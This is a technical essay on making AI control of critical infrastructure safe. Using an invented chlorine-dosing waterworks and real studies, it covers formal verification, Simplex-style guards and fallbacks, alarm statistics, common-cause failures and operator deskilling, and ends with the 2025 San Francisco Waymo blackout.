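
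AI also forecasts some aspects of cyclones well and others badly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that an older AI model, Pangu-Weather, led on storm tracks overall but did poorly on rare storms that turned suddenly. Newer ensembles predict location better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, report that the best one beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, though it still underestimated peak winds. That weakness may not be permanent. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and has run live since June 2025. Its developers say it forecasts intensity better than a specialised hurricane model.

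The replies weaken the claim that AI can't forecast local records, but not the findings of the cyclone experiment. As Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge, a record in one place may resemble weather that a global model has seen elsewhere. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in all regions from the training data, and the model then failed to forecast them. The AI at the invented waterworks is closer to the model in that experiment, because it has learned from only one river.

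The works could repeat the experiment with little effort. If its ten years of records include 30 floods, engineers could train one version of the AI without the five worst floods and another without five ordinary ones, then test both on the five worst. If the version trained without the worst floods did much worse, the finished AI would probably also do badly in a flood more severe than all 30. Adding records from other rivers might help, if their water behaves similarly.

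### Proving a limit for every input

Testing always leaves unchecked cases between the tested ones. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a stated range. The method is easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand.

Suppose an invented network decides how much chlorine to add on top of the ordinary dose of 2.0 mg/l. Its inputs are the muddiness of the water, x₁, and its temperature, x₂, each scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values on record. It has two units, and each outputs zero if its sum is negative:

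h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The extra chlorine is y = h₁ + h₂. On an ordinary day, an extra 1.0 mg/l would bring the residual to the upper limit of 2.0 mg/l, so engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.

The quickest method, interval bounds, treats each unit separately. Since x₁ − x₂ can't exceed 1, neither can h₁. The same is true of x₁ + x₂ − 1 and h₂, so the output can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0 and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1, so they can't both reach 1 at once.

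Dividing the range of x₂ into strips tightens the bound. If x₂ is between 0 and 0.5, then h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, the two maximums swap and the total is again 1.5. With *n* equal strips, the bound is 1 + 1/*n*, so 100 strips give a bound of 1.01.

To find the exact maximum, engineers check each combination of units that could be on, meaning above zero. If both are on, the x₂ terms cancel and y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If only h₁ is on, y = x₁ − x₂, and if only h₂ is on, y = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Neither can exceed 1. If both are off, y is 0. The maximum is therefore 1, and the network reaches it whenever the water is as muddy as the worst on record, whatever its temperature.

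The number of on-off patterns doubles with each added unit, from four for two units to about 10³⁰ for 100. Practical verifiers avoid checking most of them individually by using quick bounds to rule out whole groups at once, but they can still run out of time on large networks.

A single line of code that caps the extra chlorine at 1.0 would enforce the same limit without a proof. Verification is more useful for properties that link the output to the input. In the small network, for example, h₁ and h₂ can only rise or stay the same as x₁ rises, so muddier water alone never makes the network cut the dose, which a cap could not guarantee.

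### Verified networks on the power grid

This approach suits *optimal power flow*, the calculation grid operators use to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading any line. A neural network can approximate the answer much faster than a conventional solver, but its settings might overload a line, and capping each generator's output wouldn't prevent that.

Tests alone do not show how large a model's worst error could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes a neural network for optimal power flow and two related calculations. The laboratory tested it with up to 20 lines, transformers or other components out of service. The network's median error in balancing power was about a third of that of DC solvers, which use simplified equations, but a median can be low even when a few errors are very large. The laboratory also says that accurate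 results on an entirely unseen grid layout remain an open challenge.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated how far a neural network's outputs could violate a power grid's limits in the worst case. They wrote those limits and the on-off states of the network's neurons as one optimisation problem, which they solved for test grids with up to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The proven worst violation was up to ten times as large as the worst they found by sampling. It tended to occur at the edge of the input range, and it shrank when they trained the network on a wider range than the one they verified.

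*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier et al., 2023) has since reported speed-ups that can exceed a hundredfold over a leading general-purpose solver. But both studies used the simplified DC equations, and large transmission grids have thousands of buses. Verification is practical for small networks and test grids, but these results don't establish that it is practical for the full physics of a national grid.

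A proof covers only the input range its engineers chose, so it can be correct and still not protect people when a reading falls outside that range. Suppose the muddiness sensor at the example waterworks gets dirty and reads 1.2 on a clear day, 20% above the highest value on record. The small network would then add 1.4 mg/l, more than the proven maximum of 1.0, and the residual would rise to 2.4 mg/l, which is over the limit.

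An enormous range of inputs would include combinations that can't occur, such as record heating demand on the hottest day of the year, and the worst case among them might make a good network look unusable. Engineers have to base the range on what the river and sensors can produce, including faulty readings, and something outside the network has to reject any input beyond it.

A faulty reading can also fall inside the range. If the same sensor sticks at 0.1 during a flood, the network will add at most 0.1 mg/l of chlorine. That output is well within the proven limit, but the water will be under-chlorinated.

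## Designing the fallback for when the AI is wrong or unavailable

A guard that rejects an unsafe dose has to send the pump a better one in time for it to help. CISA advises operators to build in ways for an AI to fail without disrupting critical operations, and to plan how staff will bypass or replace it, but it leaves the design to them. For AI that controls equipment, engineers can use an arrangement called Simplex, in which a simple controller they trust backs up a complicated one they can't fully check.

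### The Simplex arrangement

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with the example of sorting a list. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to prove correct, but it is easy to check whether its output is in order. Engineers can therefore run the fast program, check its result, and use a slow but proven program whenever the result is wrong or late.

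Controlling equipment is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. The guard checks something easier, which is whether the trusted controller could still keep the equipment safe after the command. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The guard predicts the state the equipment will be in after carrying it out.
3. If the trusted controller could keep the equipment within its limits from that state, the guard passes the command on.
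4. If not, the guard discards the command and the trusted controller takes over.

Engineers call the states that pass this test *recoverable*. Some states within the limits are not recoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

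The guard therefore has to act early. Suppose an AI is driving a train towards a stop signal at the train's top speed of 20 metres a second, and the brakes slow it by 1 metre a second every second. Stopping takes v²/2a = 20²/2 = 200 metres. If the brakes take two seconds to respond, the train covers another 40 metres, and if the guard checks once a second, the train can travel 20 more between checks. The guard has to brake as soon as the signal is less than 260 metres away. At 250 metres the train is still short of the signal, but after one more second under the AI it would be 230 metres away and need 240 to stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same kind of margin, based on the fastest rate of change and the time between checks.

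The trusted controller can perform worse than the AI as long as it is predictable. Sha gives a real-world example, the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, but its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the old laws can handle.

A guard can also override a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

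Because the guard doesn't depend on how the AI works, engineers don't have to verify it again after every retraining. This is a big advantage when the model's own test evidence expires each month. But if retraining makes unsafe commands ten times as frequent, a guard that misses the same fraction will let through ten times as many. Hobbs and colleagues also hold that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a guard.

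Proving that the fallback controller is safe may be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace that proof. The fallback keeps proposing complete plans for reaching a safe state, and the guard stores the latest one that passes these checks. If the fallback later fails to find a new plan, the equipment follows the stored one. The guarantee still depends on a model that predicts what the equipment will do, and real equipment does not match its model exactly.

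The protection also depends on the guard running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guard and the trusted controller have to run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. In the invented dosing example, both should run on the local controller beside the pump, because that controller keeps working when the AI's server crashes.

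### Sixty minutes at the waterworks

In the invented waterworks, a new dose can't correct water that is already in the pipe. That water takes 60 minutes to reach the first customer, so three periods must add up to less than that: *detection*, until something identifies the bad water; *switching*, until the fallback takes over; and *recovery*, the time to close the valve and check it. The table assumes automatic switching and, for the two probes, a five-minute wait for a second reading to confirm the first.

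| What catches the error | Detection | Switching | Recovery | Total | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard checking each command before the pump | Under a second | Under a second | Not needed | About 0 | 60 min |
| Probe 5 minutes from the pump | 10 min | 1 min | 10 min | 21 min | 39 min |
| Probe 40 minutes from the pump | 45 min | 1 min | 10 min | 56 min | 4 min |

With the far probe, the response took 65 minutes when staff had to confirm the reading by hand and get approval, so automatic switching brings it just within the limit. But if the flow rises by 25% in the morning, the water reaches the probe in 32 minutes and the customer in 48. Detection, switching and recovery then take 32 + 5 + 1 + 10 = 48 minutes, which leaves no margin. Late detection also wastes more water, because staff have to drain 46 minutes' worth from the pipe instead of 11.

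Checking the command is clearly best, but it requires the guard to have its own estimate of how much chlorine the water will use up. Suppose the guard calculates this from muddiness and temperature with a simple formula that is accurate to 0.1 mg/l. If the true figure can change by another 0.1 mg/l before the next command, the guard needs a margin of 0.2 mg/l. It should accept only doses with an estimated residual between 0.7 and 1.8 mg/l, which is 0.2 mg/l inside the limits at each end. On an ordinary day, when the water uses up 1.0 mg/l, the AI can set any dose from 1.7 to 2.8 mg/l. If the AI stops sending commands, the guard keeps checking the AI's last dose until that dose expires after ten minutes.

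The rule-based controller, though the obvious fallback, is a poor choice during a flood like the one described earlier, because the water uses up 1.8 mg/l and the controller's dose would leave a residual of only 0.2 mg/l. The guard would then replace a questionable dose with a dangerous one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the region from which the fallback can recover.

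A cruder fallback works in more conditions. A fixed chlorine dose of 2.5 mg/l, delivered in proportion to the flow, keeps the residual within limits as long as the water uses up between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/l. The residual is 1.5 mg/l on an ordinary day and 0.7 mg/l in the flood. The water may taste of chlorine, but this method needs no chlorine probe and an engineer can check the dose with one line of arithmetic.

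The guard could also correct a dose without switching to the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that choose the safe command closest to the original one. If the AI sets a dose of 1.5 mg/l on an ordinary day, such a filter would send 1.7. This avoids sudden jumps, but it could leave a faulty AI in control for days, with the dose at the edge of the acceptable range. The works might allow three corrections in a row before switching to the fallback.

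Returning control to the AI too soon can make the plant switch back and forth between controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends a minimum time under the fallback, long enough for the system to settle. In the invented plant, the first water under the fallback's control takes 40 minutes to reach the far probe. Requiring another 80 minutes of steady readings would make the minimum two hours.

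### Deciding when to switch

Fixed limits are the simplest trigger for the fallback. A rule that rejects doses below 1.5 mg/l or above 3.0 is easy to test and acts at once, but it would accept a dose of 2.0 during a flood, when the water needs 2.8.

Physical-consistency checks compare readings that have to agree if everything is working. A works that treats 500 cubic metres of water an hour at 2.0 mg/l uses 1.0 kg of chlorine an hour. If the scales under the chlorine tank show that only 0.6 kg was used in an hour, the water received an average of 1.2 mg/l, whatever the AI commanded, and its residual is about 0.2 mg/l. This check detects a worn pump or a faulty flow meter, but not a wrong dose that the pump delivered accurately.

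Detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure how far the current readings are from the training data. They can find combinations that limits on each reading would miss. Suppose muddiness and temperature usually rise together at the works, with a correlation of ρ = 0.8. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two readings, each measured in standard deviations from its average. A common measure of distance, named after the statistician Mahalanobis, is

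D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is 4.4 when the water is two standard deviations warmer and muddier than average, but 40 when it is equally muddy and two standard deviations colder than average. If the readings follow a bell curve, only 1% of ordinary ones have a D² above 9.2, so a detector with that threshold would accept the warm muddy water and flag the cold muddy water.

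The AI may still get the dose right when an input is unfamiliar, and a false reading can look ordinary, as when a probe sticks at 1.2 mg/l. CISA advises operators to compare false alarms with the number of real problems. With the river in flood 2% of the time, the 1% false alarm rate on ordinary readings would give the works about 1,030 false alarms a year, compared with three floods. At two hours each, the false alarms could stop the AI from controlling the dose for almost a quarter of the year.

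Waiting for three unfamiliar readings in a row would remove most of these alarms if they are scattered, but it takes ten minutes longer. People also have limited patience with unnecessary alarms. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Its engineers measured how late pilots would pull up, and treated a recovery as acceptable only if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

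*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to put an interval around its next prediction. Suppose the AI predicts the residual that each dose will leave, and staff have checked 99 predictions from random times over the past year against hand tests. They rank the errors by size, ignoring sign, and the 95th smallest is 0.15 mg/l. The interval is the prediction plus or minus 0.15 mg/l. If the next case is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 95% chance that the measured residual will fall within the interval.

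In general, with *n* past errors and an acceptable miss rate of α, the engineer takes the *k*th smallest error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up (and n is large enough that k is at most n). The guarantee is

P(true value is in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

The guard can switch to the fallback whenever part of the interval is outside the limits. A predicted residual of 0.6 mg/l would trigger the switch, because the interval extends down to 0.45 mg/l.

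The guarantee holds for any model and any pattern of errors, but it requires the past cases and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order makes no difference to their probability. Drift breaks this condition because later errors tend to be larger than earlier ones. If the probe has been fouling for five weeks at 0.02 mg/l a week, the AI's predictions may now be 0.1 mg/l too high. Assuming the original errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the interval would contain the true residual only about 74% of the time. The interval would still extend 0.15 mg/l on each side of the prediction, so nothing on the screen would show the change.

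Even without drift, the 95% is an average over all conditions. If floods take up 2% of the time, and the interval is always wrong during floods but right 97% of the time in ordinary weather, its overall coverage is still about 95% (0.98 × 0.97). The works would need separate intervals for floods, based on errors from past floods. With α at 5%, the formula requires at least 19 such errors, and they should come from different floods.

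No single trigger covers all these cases. The invented works could reasonably use fixed limits and the guard's chlorine estimate to reject individual doses, consistency checks to find faulty equipment, and the two statistical methods to reduce the AI's authority before a dose becomes unsafe.

### Levels of service before shutdown

Engineers call a planned reduction in service *graceful degradation*. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from the US standards agency NIST, lists it among the strict requirements of infrastructure. One of the note's examples is an AI that degrades "gracefully and transparently" while alerting its supervisors. The note announces guidance that NIST has yet to write, so it doesn't explain how to design the levels of reduced service.

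The table gives a possible set for the invented works, which now also has a tank holding six hours' supply of treated water.

| Level | Dosing | When to use it | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | AI sets the dose, guard checks it | Normal conditions | None |
| Advice only | Operator approves the AI's larger changes | Unfamiliar inputs, or repeated rejections by the guard | None |
| Rule-based | Simple controller uses the chlorine probe | AI unavailable, river normal, probes agree | None |
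| Fixed dose | 2.5 mg/l in proportion to flow | Flood, or no trustworthy chlorine reading | Possibly a taste of chlorine |
| Reduced production | Higher dose at 60% of normal flow; tank supplies the rest | Water uses up more than 2.0 mg/l | None for 15 hours |
| Production stopped | None; tank supplies everything | No safe dosing possible | None for 6 hours, then no water |

Reduced production is a fallback that is easy to overlook. The pump can deliver at most 3.0 mg/l at normal flow but 5.0 mg/l at 60% of normal flow, so the works can treat much dirtier water when it runs slower. The tank then has to supply only 40% of demand, so six hours of storage lasts 15 hours. A plan with only "AI on" and "plant off" would lose the extra nine hours. If the local controller fails, staff can also dose by hand if they have kept in practice.

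The works won't always go through the levels in order. It should skip the rule-based controller during a flood or while a technician has the probe out for cleaning. Hobbs and colleagues call such conditions *interlocks*, and the F-16 system has several. For example, it won't start a recovery while the aircraft is landing or refuelling in the air.

The system should drop to a lower level automatically when time is short, but a person can decide when to move back up. Every move should raise an alarm. Otherwise the works could run on its fixed dose for weeks without anyone noticing that its main controller had failed and that it had one fewer fallback left.

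The same approach works for AI that only gives advice. If a grid operator's AI demand forecast stops working, the operator can switch to an older model and keep more spare generation available. If that model fails too, the operator can use the demand from a similar recent day as the forecast and keep even more spare generation available. Each step costs more but keeps the power on.

### When one fault disables both the AI and its guard

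Suppose the AI gives one unsafe dosing command per 1,000 hours and the guard misses one in 1,000 of these commands. If the two fail independently, an unsafe command reaches the pump about once every million hours, or 114 years.

Now suppose that 1% of the unsafe commands come from a sensor fault that also blinds the guard. The muddiness sensor might stick at a low value during a flood, so that the AI doses too little and the guard, using the same sensor, calculates that the dose is fine. This is a *common-cause failure*. If the AI gives λ unsafe commands an hour, the guard misses a fraction *q* of the ordinary ones, and a fraction *c* have a shared cause, the hazard rate is

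λ × [(1 − c) × q + c]

With these figures, the rate is 0.001 × (0.00099 + 0.01), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. Unsafe doses now reach the pump about once every ten years, 11 times as often as before, so the works misses its target of at most one dangerous failure in 20 years.

Even a guard that missed only one ordinary unsafe command in 10,000 would cut the rate by just 8%, because almost all the remaining hazard comes from the shared sensor. To meet the target with the original guard, no more than about one unsafe command in 210 can have a shared cause. To show this with 95% confidence, the works would have to observe about 640 unsafe commands, none with a shared cause, which would take 73 years at one per 1,000 hours. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes in the design, by listing every sensor, power supply, clock, network and data source that both the AI and the guard use.

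Separate hardware and separate teams don't guarantee that systems will fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program without discussing it with each other. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the million tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

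In Knight and Leveson's study, four programmers separately assumed that they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. Every shared fault found in the first analysis involved versions from both universities, so different teachers and computers had not prevented these faults. Knight and Leveson studied only one small program, and they caution that their result doesn't make multiple versions useless, only less reliable than they would be if they failed independently.

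Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recently repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support both points. They gave the agents the same specification and tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. They then tried every possible group of three programs, with the majority deciding the answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. This threefold reduction is useful, but on the same figures, independent programs would have cut failures by a factor of more than a thousand.

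Language models also tend to share wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. An operator who buys the two best models from different suppliers may therefore get less diversity than expected.

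Voting among such models can even reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer and could outvote the correct ones. This effect may be stronger on exam questions with a tempting wrong option than on numerical tasks such as dosing.

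Using one language model to check another has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging less accurate models overrated their answers because it accepted mistakes it also made. This is a strong reason not to use a second language model as the guard for an AI agent that operates equipment.

Some older systems run two programs and check whether their results differ, without trying to decide which is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed, and an Airbus flap control that disconnected in the same situation. This works well where a safe state is available, but it can't detect an error when both programs give the same wrong answer.

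Differences are more useful when engineers choose them to remove a specific shared cause of failure. At the invented works, the guard could have its own muddiness sensor of another type, with separate wiring and power. Staff could clean the two sensors on different days. If this reduced the shared fraction from 1% to 0.1%, an unsafe dose would reach the pump about once in 57 years, even if the guard were no more reliable.

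## Keeping operators able to take over

If every automatic fallback at the hypothetical waterworks fails, someone has to set the chlorine dose by hand. That person may not have done so for months and will probably have to start during a flood.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who end up monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Something is usually wrong with the process by then, so taking over requires more skill than ordinary control, but the operator has had less practice.

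An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing. Operators who only monitor gradually lose this skill. In the dosing example, a practised operator changes the dose once and waits for the newly treated water to reach the far probe. One who is out of practice may keep adding chlorine because the reading hasn't moved.

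Operators also need a mental picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one. An operator called in by an alarm starts without that picture.

Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously, and warns against designing them to degrade gracefully as people do. The levels of reduced service at the invented works meet her objection only because every change of level raises an alarm.

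Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The paper is an argument supported by earlier studies, and it doesn't measure how quickly skills fade or how much practice would preserve them.

### Evidence from endoscopy

Recent measurements come mostly from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Whether it was on depended on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

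The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

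The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation or a trend over time could also explain the result. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

Lack of practice is also a weak explanation. In the second period, the doctors did 47% of the examinations in the dataset without AI, and people who practise that often are unlikely to forget how within three months. They may have become less attentive without the AI to prompt them, but the study didn't test this.

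Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the gain from the first period to the last almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. This study had no comparison group either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

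The two results conflict less than they seem to, because both are compatible with a modest loss in detection. Both studies report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding a growth after AI with the odds before. It was 0.69 in Poland (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegians (0.76 to 1.12). A ratio of 0.85, which would lower a detection rate of 28% to about 25%, lies within both intervals. This comparison is rough, since the studies used different AI products and counted different growths.

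Neither study provides much evidence about control rooms. A doctor who still does unassisted examinations gets far more practice than an operator who takes over twice a year, so operators could lose more skill.

### When the AI is still running but wrong

Operators may also have to cope with an AI that continues to give advice after it has become unreliable. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test for this and tries it on five existing datasets with 1,074 participants. Like the resilience curve, the measure adds up lost performance over time. If *p* is performance in each of *K* equal periods, as a fraction of performance before the AI got worse, then

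retained function = 1 − (1/K) × Σ (1 − p)

with any period above the earlier level counted as no loss.

The clearest results come from a chess experiment with 30 positions. For one group, the AI's advice was right 80% of the time in the first 20 positions and 20% of the time in the last 10. The share of good moves was 69.6% just before the change, 20.8% in the next five positions and 32.8% in the final five. The last two figures are 0.30 and 0.47 of the earlier level, so retained function, their average, was about 0.385. In a subgroup of 48 players who had done reasonably well before the change, only four got back to 90% of their earlier level. The moves players chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable decline, which means they could still play as well as before but followed bad advice.

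Experience only partly protects people from misleading advice. In another dataset, 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years in dermatology judged 24 cases, five of them with misleading advice. Their accuracy on those five fell from 51.0% before they saw the advice to 43.9% after. Among 244 people judging art, accuracy with misleading advice fell from 51.2% to 34.0%, and those who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. In a fifth study, on logical reasoning, a tutorial helped people judge their own performance but didn't measurably help them with misleading advice.

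None of these tasks involved infrastructure, and the chess players had only ten positions in which to adapt. Liu also inspected the datasets while developing the measure, so the measure still needs to be tested on new participants. But the chess result is a good reason to doubt drills that only switch the AI off, because they prepare operators for an outage and not for an AI that has started giving bad advice.

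### Three alarms a day

Alarms are supposed to make up for people's limited attention. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 10,000 of the hypothetical plant's five-minute intervals, and a detector catches 99% of faults but gives a false alarm in 1% of normal intervals. With 288 intervals a day, operators would get about 2.9 false alarms daily and one real alarm about every 35 days.

If *p* is the chance of a fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

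pd / (pd + (1 − p)f) = 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. Perfect detection would barely change this. Fewer false alarms would:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,051 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 105 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10.5 | 50% |

At eight minutes per hand test, 1,051 false alarms take up 140 hours a year. The bigger problem is that an operator who assumes every alarm is false will be right 99% of the time, so experience will reinforce the habit. If staff check only half the alarms, they will miss about five faults a year, compared with one every nine or ten years if they check them all.

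The works could require two detectors to agree before an alarm sounds. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% and half the alarms are real. But the pair misses 2% of faults instead of 1%, or about one fault every five years. If both detectors react to the same dirty sensor, the improvement is smaller.

### Remedies and what they cost

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At the invented works, a session should probably last two hours, because each change takes 40 minutes to show its effect. If ten operators each do one session a month, operators run the plant by hand for 20 hours, or 2.7% of the time. Dosing may be a little less accurate during those hours, but the guard can still check every dose.

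Practice on quiet days doesn't teach operators to handle floods, so the works also needs a simulator. Bainbridge says a primitive one is enough to teach how a process behaves, while fast and accurate reactions require a realistic, expensive one. Chlorine dosing is slow, so a cheap simulator that replays old floods would be enough. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommends also teaching general strategies and problem-solving. She calls it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

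She warns against making the live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Exercises with a misleading AI should take place in the simulator instead.

The works could also have operators choose a dose before they see the AI's. Liu cites research in which people who asked for AI advice were misled less often than people who received it unprompted. However, Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. With 288 doses a day, the works could reasonably limit these independent choices to once or twice a shift. CISA also suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses.

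### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer.

In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) says its cars had no notable trouble with unlit traffic signals in the first hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal and response times lengthened. Some cars stood still at intersections while they waited for responses. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

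Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the driving software mostly worked. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted in Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars.

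The city's account is harsher. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), lists at least 63 manual retrievals, an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes, and cars that blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled taxis appears to count stops rather than cars. The city's emergency director testified that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The power cut had overloaded two groups of people at Waymo at once.

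Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts staffing for the following February at about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. The assistants don't monitor cars continuously, so whoever takes a request must first understand the scene. One assistant per 43 cars can be plenty when requests arrive independently, but a power cut causes many requests at once.

A small excess of requests can cause long delays. In a hypothetical case, 20 assistants serve the affected area and each request takes a minute, so they can answer 20 a minute. If 25 a minute arrive for 55 minutes, the backlog reaches 275 and a new request waits about 14 minutes. Waiting cars also add to the congestion, and some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a post from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school.

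Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests for help and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars ask less often. This probably does more than a few extra assistants would, but marking blackouts only helps during power cuts. An earthquake or a failed phone network could cause a different surge, which is a good argument for the extra emergency staff one city supervisor called for.

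### What a takeover plan must contain

When taking over, the operator needs to see the current dose, why the AI lost control, and which sensors are in doubt. At the invented works, the screen should also list the eight doses already on their way to the far probe, or the operator may correct for them twice. The emergency that forces the takeover may also disable the computer displays operators are used to. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to wire the main readings directly to the panel and leave only the detail to software.

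The plan also has to allow time for people to understand the situation. Suppose an operator needs 20 minutes for that and 10 to close the outlet valve and check it. If the near probe detects the fault after 10 minutes, the total is 40 minutes, within the 60-minute limit. The far probe takes 45 minutes, which brings the total to 75. That is too late, so automatic switching has to come first. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge's rule is that the response must be automatic. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built.

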